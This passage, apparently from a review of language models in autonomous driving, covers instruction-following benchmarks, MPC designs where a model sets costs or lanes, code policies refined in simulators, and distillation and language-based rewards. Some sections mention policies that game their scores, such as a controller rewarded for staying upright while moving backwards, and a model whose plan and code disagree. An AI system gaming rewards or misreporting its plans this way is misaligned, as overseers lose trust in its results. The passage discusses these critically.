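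| System | Setting | Individual success | Paired success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | CARLA | 12.2% | 0% | 50.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | CARLA | 8.1% | 1.0% | 62.7 |
| SimLingo | CARLA | 7.8% | 1.0% | 65.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reconstructed roads | 11.7% | 0% | 97.2 |
| SimLingo | Reconstructed roads | 6.7% | 3.3% | 83.1 |

Three other systems in the main CARLA comparison completed fewer than 2% of instructions. On the reconstructed roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road, but it completed no pairs of instructions. In one scene, it stayed in its lane both when told to keep its lane and when told to move left, and it earned a full driving score each time.

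You and colleagues emphasise that 93.2% of the successful CARLA runs had no successful counterpart, but a model that tries to follow instructions and usually fails could produce much the same figure as one that ignores them. If success on the two instructions were unrelated, a system that succeeds 8% of the time would complete the partner instruction for only about 8% of its successes, leaving about 92% without a counterpart.

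Other results separate the two explanations better. LMDrive completed 14 instructions in all three wordings but never completed the alternative to any of them, which suggests that it drove the same way whatever the instruction. In a test on recorded driving from Waymo's dataset, the reference trajectories for two opposing instructions were about 4 metres apart on average, but those predicted by four models differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. The test used no controller or simulated car, so the instructions must have had little effect on the models' plans.

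Instructions with several steps, such as visiting two places in order or taking a fallback route under some condition, were even harder, and none of the 504 runs succeeded. Some of these failures may be due to unfamiliar surroundings, since Alpamayo, for instance, was trained on real roads and not on CARLA. But given these results, a good driving score or a sensible explanation should not be taken as evidence that language is controlling the car.

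### Meta-actions and their effects

One way to narrow the gap is to restrict the model to a fixed set of decisions. *DriveMLM* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used decisions that the planner in Baidu's Apollo already accepted. The model chose one of four speed decisions (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) and one of five path decisions (follow the lane, change left or right, or briefly borrow the lane on either side). Apollo's motion planner then turned the choice into a trajectory. Conventional software thus still handled geometry and dynamics, and it had no ambiguous sentences to interpret.

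After training on 280 hours of simulated driving, DriveMLM scored 76.1 on a set of CARLA routes, against 71.4 for Apollo's own decision rules. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for collisions and traffic violations. It completed more of the routes (98.1% against 92.2%) but did slightly worse on violations, so DriveMLM's advantage came from getting stuck less often.

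Limiting a model to a short list of commands prevents nonsensical output, but the model can still choose a command that is wrong for the scene. DriveMLM chose the same pair of decisions as a human driver 75% of the time in the simulator. Agreement fell to about 40% on real images, with no further training.

A model would choose better if it knew the consequences of each option. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAPL*, have a language model estimate four effects of a meta-action over the next several steps: progress, crash risk, energy use and comfort. They do not trust the estimates as they stand. A separate network learns the same four quantities from simulated runs, where a program can calculate them. For crash risk the formula is

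risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_L)

where p₁ to p_L are the risks at each of the L steps. A risk of 2% at each of ten steps adds up to about 18%, which is easy to misjudge by reasoning in words. A further small network learns to correct the language model's estimates to agree with the simulator-based ones. The corrected values form part of the reward used to train a compact driving policy.

In four simulated settings, between 2.2% and 5.2% of GAPL's runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.1% to 5.8% for the best competing method. Removing only the language model raised GAPL's average deviation from the target path from about 7.4 to 9.1. Removing only the simulator-based estimates had a larger effect, raising it to 10.4.

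Cui and colleagues also report a higher total reward for GAPL than for competing methods, but that reward includes the signals on which they trained GAPL, so it is a poor basis for comparison. Each decision took 125 to 138 milliseconds, including one call to a small language model. They ran all the tests in a simple simulator, and the network that supplies the corrections would carry any errors in that simulator over to a real car.

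### Letting the model set up an optimisation problem

Model predictive control (MPC) offers a wider choice than a menu without leaving the vehicle's physics to the language model. Several times a second, the controller searches for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that solves a problem of the following form, where xₖ is the car's predicted state (position, heading and speed) after k short steps of length Δτ.

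| Part of the problem | Meaning | Can the language model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise J = Σ Jₖ(xₖ, uₖ) | Total cost of straying from the lane or target speed, harsh commands and so on | Yes, by changing targets or weights |
| x₀ = current state | The plan starts where the car is now | No |
| xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ, uₖ)Δτ | The car moves as its dynamics f allow | No |
| g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 | Limits, such as maximum steering and minimum distance to other vehicles | Only by choosing a task that brings certain limits with it |
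| h(xₖ, uₖ) = 0 | Conditions that must hold exactly, such as being in a chosen lane | In some designs, by choosing the lane |

**Changing the cost function.** In LanguageMPC, a 2023 system, GPT-3.5 advised a controller every few seconds. The controller's cost function had three parts, for following a reference path, acting smoothly and keeping a safe distance, and the language model chose their weights from a prepared set. The model could also suggest an acceleration and steering angle, and the cost function then penalized departures from the suggestion. Because language models handle exact numbers poorly, Sha and colleagues had the model pick a range and used its midpoint. The model also decided which surrounding vehicles the controller should consider.

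They compared this with the same kind of controller using fixed weights, in 25 difficult scenes of each type. At junctions without traffic lights, collisions fell from two to none and failures to arrive fell from four to one, but the average crossing time rose from 31 to 42 seconds. In scenes with a sudden obstacle, collisions fell from eight to three.

The design's weakness is that it treats safe distance only as a penalty, which other penalties can outweigh. If the language model wrongly marks a nearby vehicle as irrelevant, the controller leaves that vehicle out of its calculation entirely. It still returns a smooth plan, and its output shows no sign of the mistake.

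**Choosing a lane under hard limits.** A strict limit can reveal such a mistake. In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 choose only the target lane. The controller then had to find commands that put the car in that lane while keeping a minimum distance from the predicted positions of other vehicles. If no such commands existed, the software told the model to choose again. If that failed too, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

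For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s when the model suggests moving left immediately, a manoeuvre that takes 2 seconds. In the left lane, another car is 20 metres behind and travelling at 35 m/s. Even if the first car accelerates at its limit of 2 m/s², the gap after t seconds is 20 − 10t + t² metres, which is only 4 metres when the car completes the lane change. If the minimum distance is 10 metres, no permitted command satisfies the limits, so the controller can detect the flaw in the suggestion without processing the model's reasoning.

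Wang and colleagues recorded no collisions in five short simulated runs, whereas an earlier language-model driver with a simple controller crashed in four of its five runs. Choosing the lane in advance also simplified the optimisation, because the controller no longer had to compare lanes. The test was small, and the distance limits protected the car only if the other vehicles stayed within their predicted ranges.

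In the example above, the requested lane change is not yet possible but becomes safe once the faster car has passed. Rejecting it outright would waste a good suggestion and might leave the model repeating it. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a temporary optimization problem that links the old task to the new one. The limits of the current task, such as staying in the lane, remain strict. The limits of the requested task become penalties, which grow with the square of the violation for limits of the form g ≤ 0. The controller therefore adjusts speed and position until the new task is feasible. If this takes more than 50 steps, it returns to the old task and reports the failure to the model.

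In tests of the system with GPT-4o on a crowded simulated motorway, with a passenger in a hurry, all 30 runs finished without a collision. When a simple feedback controller carried out the model's decisions instead, only 4 of 30 runs did. Nine of the 133 lane changes GPT-4o chose broke the distance limit at the moment of decision, although GPT-4o had been prompted to keep that distance. The system's own controller made seven of the nine safe by adjusting the car before the lane change, and rejected the other two.

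When Atsuta and colleagues then removed the safety instruction from the prompt, the number of lane changes that needed help rose from 7 to 52, but there were still no collisions. This is good evidence that the optimiser, not the wording of the prompt, kept the car safe. However, the simulation paused while the model generated each answer, so the experiment did not test the timing part of the gap.

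Infeasibility reveals an error only if the error breaks a written limit within the period the controller plans for. Atsuta and colleagues' controller planned 1 second ahead. In the numerical example, the gap after 1 second is still 11 metres, so a controller with that horizon would not detect the problem. A bad suggestion can also be feasible because no limit covers the danger, as when a car follows closely behind a lorry with an unstable load and the controller's limits cover only the distance to the lorry.

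### How much of the gap does offline use close?

Without the large model's delay, the timing part of the gap consists only of delays from the sensors and the finished program, which are much shorter and easier to measure.

Writing the policy offline makes consistency easier to check, because the code exists before the car moves and an engineer can compare it with the model's plan. A model can still write one thing in its plan and another in its code, as Sol did with its resolution about cone colours. The paired method from *Language2Drive* would also work here. An engineer would request two programs with opposite behaviour, run both in the same scene, and check whether they differ as requested.

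A generated program usually receives distances and positions from the perception software, so the large model no longer has to estimate them from an image. But the system must still determine which side of a row of cones is the road. A map can supply that information on an ordinary street, but at roadworks the perception software has to work it out. It could make the same mistake that ended eight attempts at the first corner, and the program would then follow the wrong lane, however accurately it steered.

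A driving program represents the car's dynamics as numbers, and *DrivingBench* shows how easily those numbers can be wrong. The researchers told the model that at full steering and 1 m/s the car needs about 60 seconds to turn through 90 degrees, which corresponds to a turning radius of 38 metres. The 60-second figure came from a calibration run, but in the actual trials the radius was about 16 metres. A car that turns in a quarter circle has to start one radius before the centreline of the new lane, so a program based on the prompt would have begun the turn 22 metres too early. A model driving live can detect that the car is turning faster than expected, but a finished program will detect it only if it includes a feedback controller or a check.

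Offline use gives developers time to correct a program. They can run it through thousands of simulated scenes, return each failure to the model and ask for a revision. The results from GAPL suggest that such feedback can contribute more than the language model's own estimates. Each revision needs a new test because accurate reflection alone is not enough, as Sol and Grok showed.

If a program written offline chooses only a lane, a target speed or a set of weights, an optimiser in the car (an MPC controller) can still enforce the steering and distance limits in every cycle. The controller can also reject a choice that it cannot carry out, so the program needs a rule for what to do when that happens.

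## Simulation experiments with driving policies written as code

Most researchers who study code policies have the language model correct its programs in a simulator, using a generate-and-refine loop:

1. The developer describes the task: the program's inputs, with names and units, the functions it can call, the outputs it must return and the goal.
2. The model writes one or more programs.
3. A simulator runs each program in a set of scenes and records its score, any error messages and the moments before each failure.
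4. The model receives a program with its score and some of its failures, and writes a revised version.
5. The simulator runs the revision, and the developer's software keeps the best programs so far.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget of model calls runs out.
7. The developer freezes the best program and tests it in scenes that played no part in the loop.

The score is usually an average over K simulated runs. If rₖ,ₜ is the reward at time t in run k, a program π scores

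F(π) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

and the loop searches for the program with the highest F. Reinforcement learning maximises the same kind of score, but it adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, whereas each step here is a rewrite of the program.

For example, a model might write this invented policy for a car on a motorway:

```python
def choose_action(s):          # distances in m, speeds in m/s
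    if s.gap_ahead < 40:
        if s.left_gap_ahead > 40 and s.left_gap_behind > 15:
            return "LANE_LEFT"
        return "SLOWER"
    return "KEEP"
```

In one simulated run, the car is travelling at 25 m/s and comes within 40 metres of a lorry. A car in the left lane is 20 metres behind and travelling at 33 m/s. Since 20 is more than 15, the program changes lane, and the faster car hits it about 2.5 seconds later. The model receives these numbers and finds that the program checks the distance to the car behind but ignores its speed. It rewrites the inner condition:

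```python
        closing = max(0, s.left_speed_behind - s.speed)
        if s.left_gap_ahead > 40 and s.left_gap_behind > 15 + 4 * closing:
            return "LANE_LEFT"
```

The program now requires a gap of 15 + 4 × 8 = 47 metres, so the car slows down instead. But the stricter rule could leave the car stuck behind a lorry in busy traffic, so the simulator has to rerun all the scenes, including those the old version handled well. The factor of 4 is a guess, and only more runs can show whether 3 would be enough.

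### LaMPilot: a program for each instruction

*LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark for driving programs. A language model receives a passenger's instruction, such as a request to overtake, a text description of the traffic and documentation for a set of functions. It writes a Python program that calls those functions, and conventional planning and control software carries out the result. The functions contain their own safety checks, and the car switches to an autopilot if the program raises an error. As in LLM4AD, the model writes a new program for each instruction, so this is only partly offline use.

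The tests ran in HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator, with a limit of 60 seconds per task. The driving score is the success rate times the average quality of the successful runs, minus 5 points for each percentage point in the collision rate.

| Driver | Collisions | Tasks completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based car-following (IDM) | 0% | 20.4% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4, no example programs | 4.1% | 72.4% | 28.5 |
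| GPT-4, three example programs | 1.0% | 84.7% | 55.9 |
| GPT-4, after human feedback | 0.9% | 92.7% | 64.0 |
| Human with a keyboard | 0% | 98.0% | 84.6 |

The car-following rule does not use the instruction, so it completed 20.4% of tasks by chance. Llama 2, an open model, had exactly the same completion rate and driving score as the rule when it was given no examples. This suggests that most of its programs failed and left the car on autopilot.

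In the human-feedback condition, a person criticised the model's programs in 100 practice scenes and stored the satisfactory ones for reuse. This helped GPT-4, but Llama 2 could not apply the feedback, and its completion rate fell to 33%, from 63% with three examples.

A sample program from the benchmark contains the kind of mistake a reader can catch. To overtake a car, it sets a target speed of 1.5 times that car's speed. In the sample scene the other car travels at 31.1 m/s, so the target is about 168 km/h, and the program doesn't check this against a speed limit.

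### LangProp: code as the thing being trained

LaMPilot's main experiments gave the model no simulator feedback on its programs. *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole feedback loop by treating programs like the weights of a neural network in training. The language model acts as the optimiser, and it revises the programs using a report of each one's worst mistakes in place of the gradient that ordinary training uses to update weights.

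At each update, LangProp runs its programs on a batch of driving situations and ranks them by average score. It keeps up to 20, takes the best two, and finds the situations where each did worst. GPT-3.5 receives the code, those inputs, and the wrong and correct outputs, then writes two new versions of each program. A full training run took about 700 updates and 2,800 GPT-3.5 responses, and cost roughly $150.

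The finished program drives in CARLA, the three-dimensional simulator. It chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 6 m/s and a steering angle, and a simple feedback controller converts both into throttle, brake and steering commands. The correct speeds and angles come from an expert program that the researchers wrote by hand. The generated program earns 1 point for matching the expert's speed and loses 10 points for a steering angle more than 10 degrees from the expert's or for a program error.

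Ishida and colleagues varied where the training situations came from. The simplest version took all of them from recordings of the expert's driving. Another method, called DAgger, took half from the program's own driving and labelled each of these with the expert's choice. The best version used only the program's own driving and added a 10-point penalty for repeating a choice that had led to a collision or traffic violation within 2 seconds, if the expert would have chosen differently. The table gives the driving scores out of 100.

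| Driver | Training routes | Test routes | Longest6 (long routes, dense traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangProp, expert recordings only | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LangProp, DAgger | 36.2 | 41.3 | 22.6 |
| LangProp, own driving and penalties | 70.3 | 80.9 | 55.0 |
| Roach, a network trained by reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| TransFuser's hand-written expert | 69.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| The researchers' own hand-written expert | 88.9 | 95.2 | 72.7 |

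The program trained only on recordings hardly moved. When the researchers read the code, they found a rule that returned a speed of zero whenever the current speed was close to zero. This rule is nearly always right in a recording, because a car that is stationary in one frame is usually stationary in the next. But a car that starts at rest and follows the rule never sets off, so the policy scores well in an open-loop test and fails completely in a closed-loop one. This failure, known as causal confusion, also occurs in neural networks, where it is much harder to find.

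LangProp's best program beat the Roach network on all three sets of routes, though only narrowly on Longest6. It scored well below the expert it had learned from, whose core collision-avoidance logic is about 100 lines long. So in 2024, a competent engineer could still write a better driving program for this simulator than GPT-3.5 could.

Most early failures came from badly specified inputs. Ishida and colleagues found it crucial to state units and whether coordinates were relative to the car or to the map. Their final specification mistakenly gives the car's length in metres per second, but this apparently did no harm.

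### ADRD: decision trees on a crowded motorway

Zeng and colleagues used the same simulator family as LaMPilot to test the trees that ADRD's planner, coder and summarizer produce with OpenAI's o3-mini. They compared ADRD with DiLu, which queries o3-mini for every decision and gives it similar past experiences to consult, and with a small neural network trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. They measured the average time the car drove safely in 20 random scenes.

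| Traffic | PPO network | DiLu | ADRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (4 lanes) | 10.9 s | 23.0 s | 25.2 s |
| Hard (5 lanes) | 8.6 s | 16.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Extreme (6 lanes) | 5.5 s | 10.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Time per decision | 0.0002 s | 12–14 s | under 0.000001 s |

The simulator needs a decision every second, so it must have paused while DiLu's model produced each one. DiLu's driving times therefore do not reflect its delay, and the first two rows compare only the decisions of DiLu and ADRD. The small differences between them could easily be due to chance, since each setting had only 20 scenes. The PPO network is a weak baseline because it trained for only 90,000 decisions, and PPO often needs a million or more.

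ADRD's absolute results are poor for a driving policy. Its runs in the heaviest traffic lasted an average of 13.6 seconds, which means that many soon ended in a crash. Part of the reason is the limited set of actions in the simulator. The car can speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on, but its lowest speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h) and, according to the model's prompt, it cannot brake to a stop. No program could therefore avoid an obstacle that suddenly blocked every lane ahead.

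ADRD's tree and the PPO network both fit easily within a 50-millisecond control budget, while DiLu, which runs a language model in the loop, does not. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer either of them to an in-loop model, but not a reason to prefer code to a small network, which takes 0.2 milliseconds per decision and is also fast enough for any car.

### Revising code around a driving model

By late 2026, the strongest driving results from offline code revision came from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which still runs neural models in the car. It adds coded skills for merging, passing obstacles and obeying traffic rules around an existing driving model. A skill can take over the speed, for instance, while the driving model keeps steering. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters proposes tasks every five control steps. Between versions of the system, coding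 agents read records of past drives and revise the skills and the rules for combining them, while the models' weights stay fixed.

The developers revised the code on three other CARLA-based benchmarks and reserved Longest6 for testing. On its unseen routes, a driving model called AutoMoT scored 25 alone, then 36, 44 and 52 with successive versions of the code. Another model, SimLingo, rose from 22 to 36, 39 and 47 with the same versions, although the developers had built them using AutoMoT. Each model's rise to 36 includes the benefit of adding any skills at all, while the later gains come from improving an existing system. Both systems skipped the driving model on more than 71% of control steps.

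This is better evidence than a high score on the development benchmark, because the improvements carried over to new routes and to a second driving model. But the code works alongside large networks, so the evidence doesn't show how well the code would drive without them.

### What stronger coding agents have done outside driving

Coding agents have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, but researchers have tested the control programs these agents write mostly on video games and simulated robots. Though none of the results in this part concern road driving, they show what the loop can do with a capable model and where it still fails.

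In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of the environment it had to master. The agent could work out from the code how actions change the world and what earns a reward, then write a program and test it. The finished program took only the inputs a competing neural network would get. The researchers tested it from random starting conditions and never gave the agent the results.

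The programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft battles, grid mazes and a lunar lander. They also needed far fewer simulated steps. In a maze with a locked door, the agent reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a leading learned method. The advantage was much smaller for a two-legged walking robot, at about 530,000 steps compared with 633,000 for PPO.

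Access to the source code helped less than the paper's title suggests. Without it, the agent did worse on eight tasks, better on three and equally well on five. Much of its success therefore came from general skill at writing and testing programs.

The programs were weakest on tasks that required precise movement. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent only a fixed set of recordings, its programs averaged 59.9 on simulated walking and running tasks, while the best learned method averaged 80.6. On tasks for a robotic hand, the programs scored 17.4, against 34.8 for the best learned method. A driving program can avoid this weakness by leaving the exact steering to a conventional controller.

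**Separating structure from numbers.** Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude models write controllers for six Atari games, the game Flappy Bird and ten simulated robot tasks. For the robots, the model wrote only a list of useful quantities φ, such as the body's tilt or the difference between two legs. An automatic search then found the matrix of weights W in

action = clip(W φ(observation, time))

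where "clip" keeps each motor command within its limits. The division suits both tools, since language models are good at proposing which quantities matter and a numerical search is better at tuning them.

On Atari, the programs beat PPO on three of six games even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps. They selected an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 microseconds for the PPO network and 1.29 seconds for a language model that chose every action.

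One repair to a program that plays Pong closely resembles the lane-change example. The program moved its paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After receiving a record of the game, the model changed the target to where the ball would be five frames later. It also halved the distance at which the paddle stopped adjusting. The score rose from −8 to +18.

Most revisions scored lower than an earlier version. In 360 Atari games, 72% of the scores were below the run's earlier best, and 28% were more than a quarter lower than in the previous game. The best program typically appeared after 5 of the 20 attempts, so the loop has to keep the best version rather than the latest. Every program ran without crashing, so a check for error messages would have caught none of these lower scores.

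**A higher success rate with worse failures.** In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to evolve programs for the lunar lander. After about 200 model calls, the best program was a readable 59-line function with separate rules for high, middle and low altitude. Its average reward was 144, against 214 for a PPO network with a similar number of simulated steps. However, it succeeded, meaning it earned at least 200 points, in 70% of runs, against 60% for the PPO network.

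If the comparison used 10 runs per program, as the search did, the difference in success rate may be only one landing. If successful runs averaged 250 points, the code's unsuccessful runs must have averaged about −100, the penalty for a crash, while the network's averaged about +160. So when the network missed the threshold it usually came close, whereas the code failed badly, and for a car the severity of failures matters as much as their number. Guo and colleagues make a similar point, that policies with fixed decision boundaries can perform precise manoeuvres when their conditions are met but fail abruptly otherwise.

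They also found that detailed feedback makes a large difference. With about 45 model calls each, a method that described how and why runs had failed reached an average reward of 67, while two methods that mainly returned scores reached 9 and 6.

Ten months later, the programs that Zhang and colleagues obtained from GPT-6 Astra averaged 290 on a version of the same game, and their PPO network averaged 228. The set-ups differ, but stronger models have clearly changed how generated programs compare with trained networks on simple control tasks. Nobody has yet published an equivalent test of a frozen program on a full driving benchmark.

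### How multimodal is this work?

Most of these systems use a language model's knowledge of traffic or games but give the model no images. The table lists the model's inputs while it writes the program separately from the program's inputs while it runs.

| System | What the model receives | What the frozen program receives |
|---|---|---|
| LaMPilot | Text description of the traffic, function documentation | Answers from the simulator's perception functions |
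| LangProp | Input specification, wrong and right outputs, errors | Exact positions, sizes, headings and speeds |
| ADRD | Text description, paths of vehicles before a crash | Lane data, vehicle positions and speeds |
| Readable source code (Zhang) | Source code, results of test runs | Each game's own observations |
| Code to Control | Lists of objects or joint angles, records of play | The same lists |
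| Code Evolution for Control | Scores and descriptions of failures | Eight numbers describing the lander |
| MLES | Code, scores and images of the policy in action | Eight numbers, or a raw image in a racing game |

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLES, which converts each test run into pictures, for example by overlaying successive frames so that one image shows a whole path. GPT-4o-mini receives the pictures with the code. In some steps it looks for a fault in the behaviour and changes the logic, and in others it looks for a badly chosen constant. MLES still selects programs by score, but the pictures help the model explain a poor score and can reveal a program that earns points by exploiting a flaw in the game.

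Hu and colleagues tested MLES on the lunar lander and on Car Racing, in which a program steers a car around a track using an image of 96 by 96 pixels. With a budget of 2,000 model requests, MLES performed about as well as PPO on both. Of the tasks in these experiments, Car Racing is the closest to driving from camera images. But it has plain colours, no other traffic and no pedestrians, so finding the road is far easier than it would be in images from a real car's camera.

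ROSE-Drive uses a vision-language model to propose tasks while the car drives, but the coding agents that revise the skills work from execution records.

Numbers help a code-writing model set thresholds, because "20 metres behind, closing at 8 m/s" is more useful for this than a picture of two cars. Images would be most valuable when the written record leaves something out. For example, the record of a crash with falling timber might list one lorry and one obstacle, while the video also shows that the remaining planks are loose. A multimodal model could then propose a new input as well as a new rule. None of the road-driving studies has tried this with a frozen program.

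### What the frozen program needs from perception

LangProp's program receives a list of every vehicle and pedestrian within 50 metres, with exact dimensions and speed. It also receives the distances to the next red light and stop sign, and a point 4 metres ahead to steer towards. The simulator supplies this data even when a camera on the car could not capture it. Because the list includes pedestrians hidden behind parked vans, a program trained this way never has to slow down in case someone is there.

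In a real car, each number is an estimate. If perception measures the speed of the car behind in the lane-change example as 30 m/s instead of 33, the program requires a gap of 35 metres instead of 47, so it would accept a gap of 40. If perception misses the other car, the result depends on how the developer represents an empty lane. With an infinite gap, the car would change lanes at once, while a missing value might stop the program with an error.

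Objects also drop in and out of detection. Ahmed and colleagues found that some of their most useful revisions dealt with objects that had disappeared from the object list. A driving program could be revised in the same way to handle such cases if the simulator added realistic errors, such as wrong speeds, late detections and hidden pedestrians. The scores of LaMPilot, LangProp and ADRD come from tests with clean inputs, so they measure decision-making given nearly perfect knowledge of the scene.

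### Do the scores hold beyond the scenes tried?

Correcting a program one failure at a time can overfit it to the scenes where those failures occurred. LangProp's results are somewhat reassuring. Its best program scored higher on the test routes than on the training routes, but so did the hand-written expert, which suggests that the test routes are easier. On Longest6, the program scored 15 points lower than on the training routes. The expert, which was not fitted to the training routes, dropped by 16, so the heavier traffic probably explains most of the decline.

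Selecting the best of many programs also inflates the winning score. If 40 programs each succeed half the time and are ranked on 10 runs each, the luckiest will typically succeed in about 8 of its 10 runs, though it is no better than the rest. Testing the winner on new scenes at the end of the loop, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes this bias.

Testing a program from new starting positions in the same simulator cannot reveal whether it depends on how that simulator works. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, a program that cuts in aggressively will score well, even though some real drivers do not brake. An agent that reads the simulator's source code could find such a rule directly.

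The score may reward the wrong behaviour. Several robot tasks in *Code to Control* give points for every moment the robot stays upright. One controller for a humanoid robot earned a return of 473, more than the rival methods that planned with a generated model of the world, but the robot finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point. A driving score that rewards the absence of collisions has the same weakness, because a car that stays parked rarely collides and can score well without driving.

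Small changes in conditions can also break a program. Zhang and colleagues wrote maze programs for a robot that sees a square of 7 by 7 cells, and the programs succeeded every time. With a view of 5 by 5 cells, the same programs succeeded in at most 1% of runs. With a view of the whole maze, their success rates were 0% to 11%, because the extra information arrived in a format that the code was not written to handle. A carmaker that fits a better camera could have the same problem.

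The agent repaired the maze programs in a single rewrite, without any test runs, and their success rate returned to at least 98.7%. But when StarCraft units could see further than before, the same kind of rewrite lowered a program's win rate from 98% to 71%. Repairs therefore need to be tested in the simulator even when the code looks sensible.

Changes in physics reduced performance less when the program's structure still suited the task. Three Flappy Bird programs from *Code to Control* kept working unmodified under stronger gravity, added drag and a narrower gap. Some other changes only required refitting the numbers in the program. When gravity pulled upwards, no choice of numbers worked, and the game would have needed a different program. By analogy, new numbers might be enough for a car on worn tyres, but driving on the other side of the road would probably require new rules.

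### When the code becomes hard to read

A program becomes harder to inspect as it grows. When Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive driving style and increased the traffic in three stages, the decision tree grew only from 49 to 65 nodes, but its depth rose from 10 to 34. An engineer may have to follow 34 conditions in a row to understand one decision in the deepest tree. The conservative style produced a much shallower tree, so asking for cautious driving can also make the code easier to check.

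A longer search can produce a shorter program. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the best program shrank from 80 lines to 59 and performed better as the number of model calls rose from about 45 to 200. A developer could encourage shorter programs by subtracting points for length.

Engineers cannot always predict a generated program's behaviour by reading its code. For one simulated running task, Zhang and colleagues' agent wrote a program that fits a statistical model to recorded movements and uses the model's predictions as commands. An engineer can read how the program fits the model, but the behaviour depends on the fitted numbers, much as it does in a neural network. The weight matrices in *Code to Control* are easier to interpret because each column belongs to a named quantity, but the combined effect of dozens of weights becomes clear only when the robot moves.

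Readable code helps only if somebody reads it critically. Ishida and colleagues publish an example driving program that calculates stopping distance as (v − 0.1)²/(2 × 0.7), plus a margin. As a deceleration in m/s², 0.7 would be extremely gentle braking. It looks more like a typical coefficient of tyre friction, in which case the formula should multiply it by the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 6 m/s, the program calculates about 25 metres, while the corrected formula gives 2.5. The mistake makes the car stop too early, which seldom causes a collision, so feedback about collisions would be unlikely to expose it.

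## Experiments with offline rules, rewards and training labels

Labels, rewards and a teacher's internal signals are harder to inspect than a driving program, but they can carry knowledge that is hard to write as code, such as what a pedestrian looks like just before stepping off the kerb. Rules that another program looks up are easier to read.

### Training with language, driving without it

Guo and Su list nine driving systems that use language only during training. Four add a language-related training objective, as VLM-AD does with its written explanations. The other five use distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the internal signals of a large teacher network.

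Guo and Su list a closed-loop benchmark for only two of the nine. The others have results on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. Critics object that models tested on nuScenes often receive the car's own speed as an input, which reveals much of the answer.

One of the two exceptions is a distilled version of ORION, a vision-language-action model. ORION contains a language model with 7 billion parameters, but that model generates no text while the car drives. It receives image features and a fixed prompt, and outputs a single list of numbers that a planner turns into a trajectory. Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Orion-Lite*, replaced the language model with a six-layer network of 0.1 billion parameters and trained it to minimise

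loss = average difference from the teacher's numbers + driving loss

The driving loss penalises predicted collisions, leaving the road and straying from the recorded trajectory. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

| | ORION (teacher) | Orion-Lite (student) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score on Bench2Drive (closed-loop) | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Routes completed successfully | 54.6% | 55.5% |
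| Average distance from the recorded path (open-loop) | 0.68 m | 0.79 m |
| Time per step | 806 ms | 267 ms |
| Graphics memory | 31 GB | 8 GB |

The student matched recordings less closely but drove slightly better. It still took 267 milliseconds on a workstation processor, well over a 50-millisecond budget, because it kept the large vision encoder that processes the camera images.

Imitating the teacher helped. The student scored 76.0 with imitation alone, compared with 73.9 with the driving loss alone. But the student also used ORION's vision encoder, which was trained alongside the language model. In a separate test without imitation, a general-purpose encoder scored 54.3 with its weights fixed and 72.4 after further training on driving, while ORION's scored 77.4. That advantage may not come from language, since ORION's encoder was also trained to detect objects.

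The evidence that the student surpassed its teacher is weak. The scores of 73.9 and 77.4 appear to come from the same set-up, with ORION's encoder and no imitation, yet they differ by 3.5 points, which is more than the student's 2.9-point lead. A safer conclusion is that a small network can match the 7-billion-parameter model on this benchmark. Both scored far below DRIFT, which reached about 96.

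Training labels can also pass on a language model's mistakes. Guo and Su warn that language supervision rewards a model for matching what is usual in a scene, whether or not it is present. If a labelling model writes "pedestrian waiting" for every zebra crossing, the model trained on those labels may learn to brake at empty ones.

### Language goals as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward instead of a correct answer for every scene. With a simple collision penalty, the network learns only after a crash. Distance is a poor substitute, because a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road may be equally far away.

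*VLM-RL* (2024) instead calculates a reward from a description of the desired scene. It uses a model with two encoders, one for images and one for text, that convert both into vectors in the same space. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

reward = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

The result is close to 1 when the image and description match closely. This suits a robot with a concrete goal, such as putting a cube in a box, but "drive safely" doesn't describe a particular image. VLM-RL therefore contrasts a description of a good state with one of a bad state.

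*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score as half the similarity to a clear road minus half the similarity to a collision between two cars. It also uses a detector to find people, cycles, motorcycles and animals in the camera image. When the detector finds one, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters receives several recent frames and describes the risk, for example a pedestrian crossing ahead. A second score compares the current image with that description.

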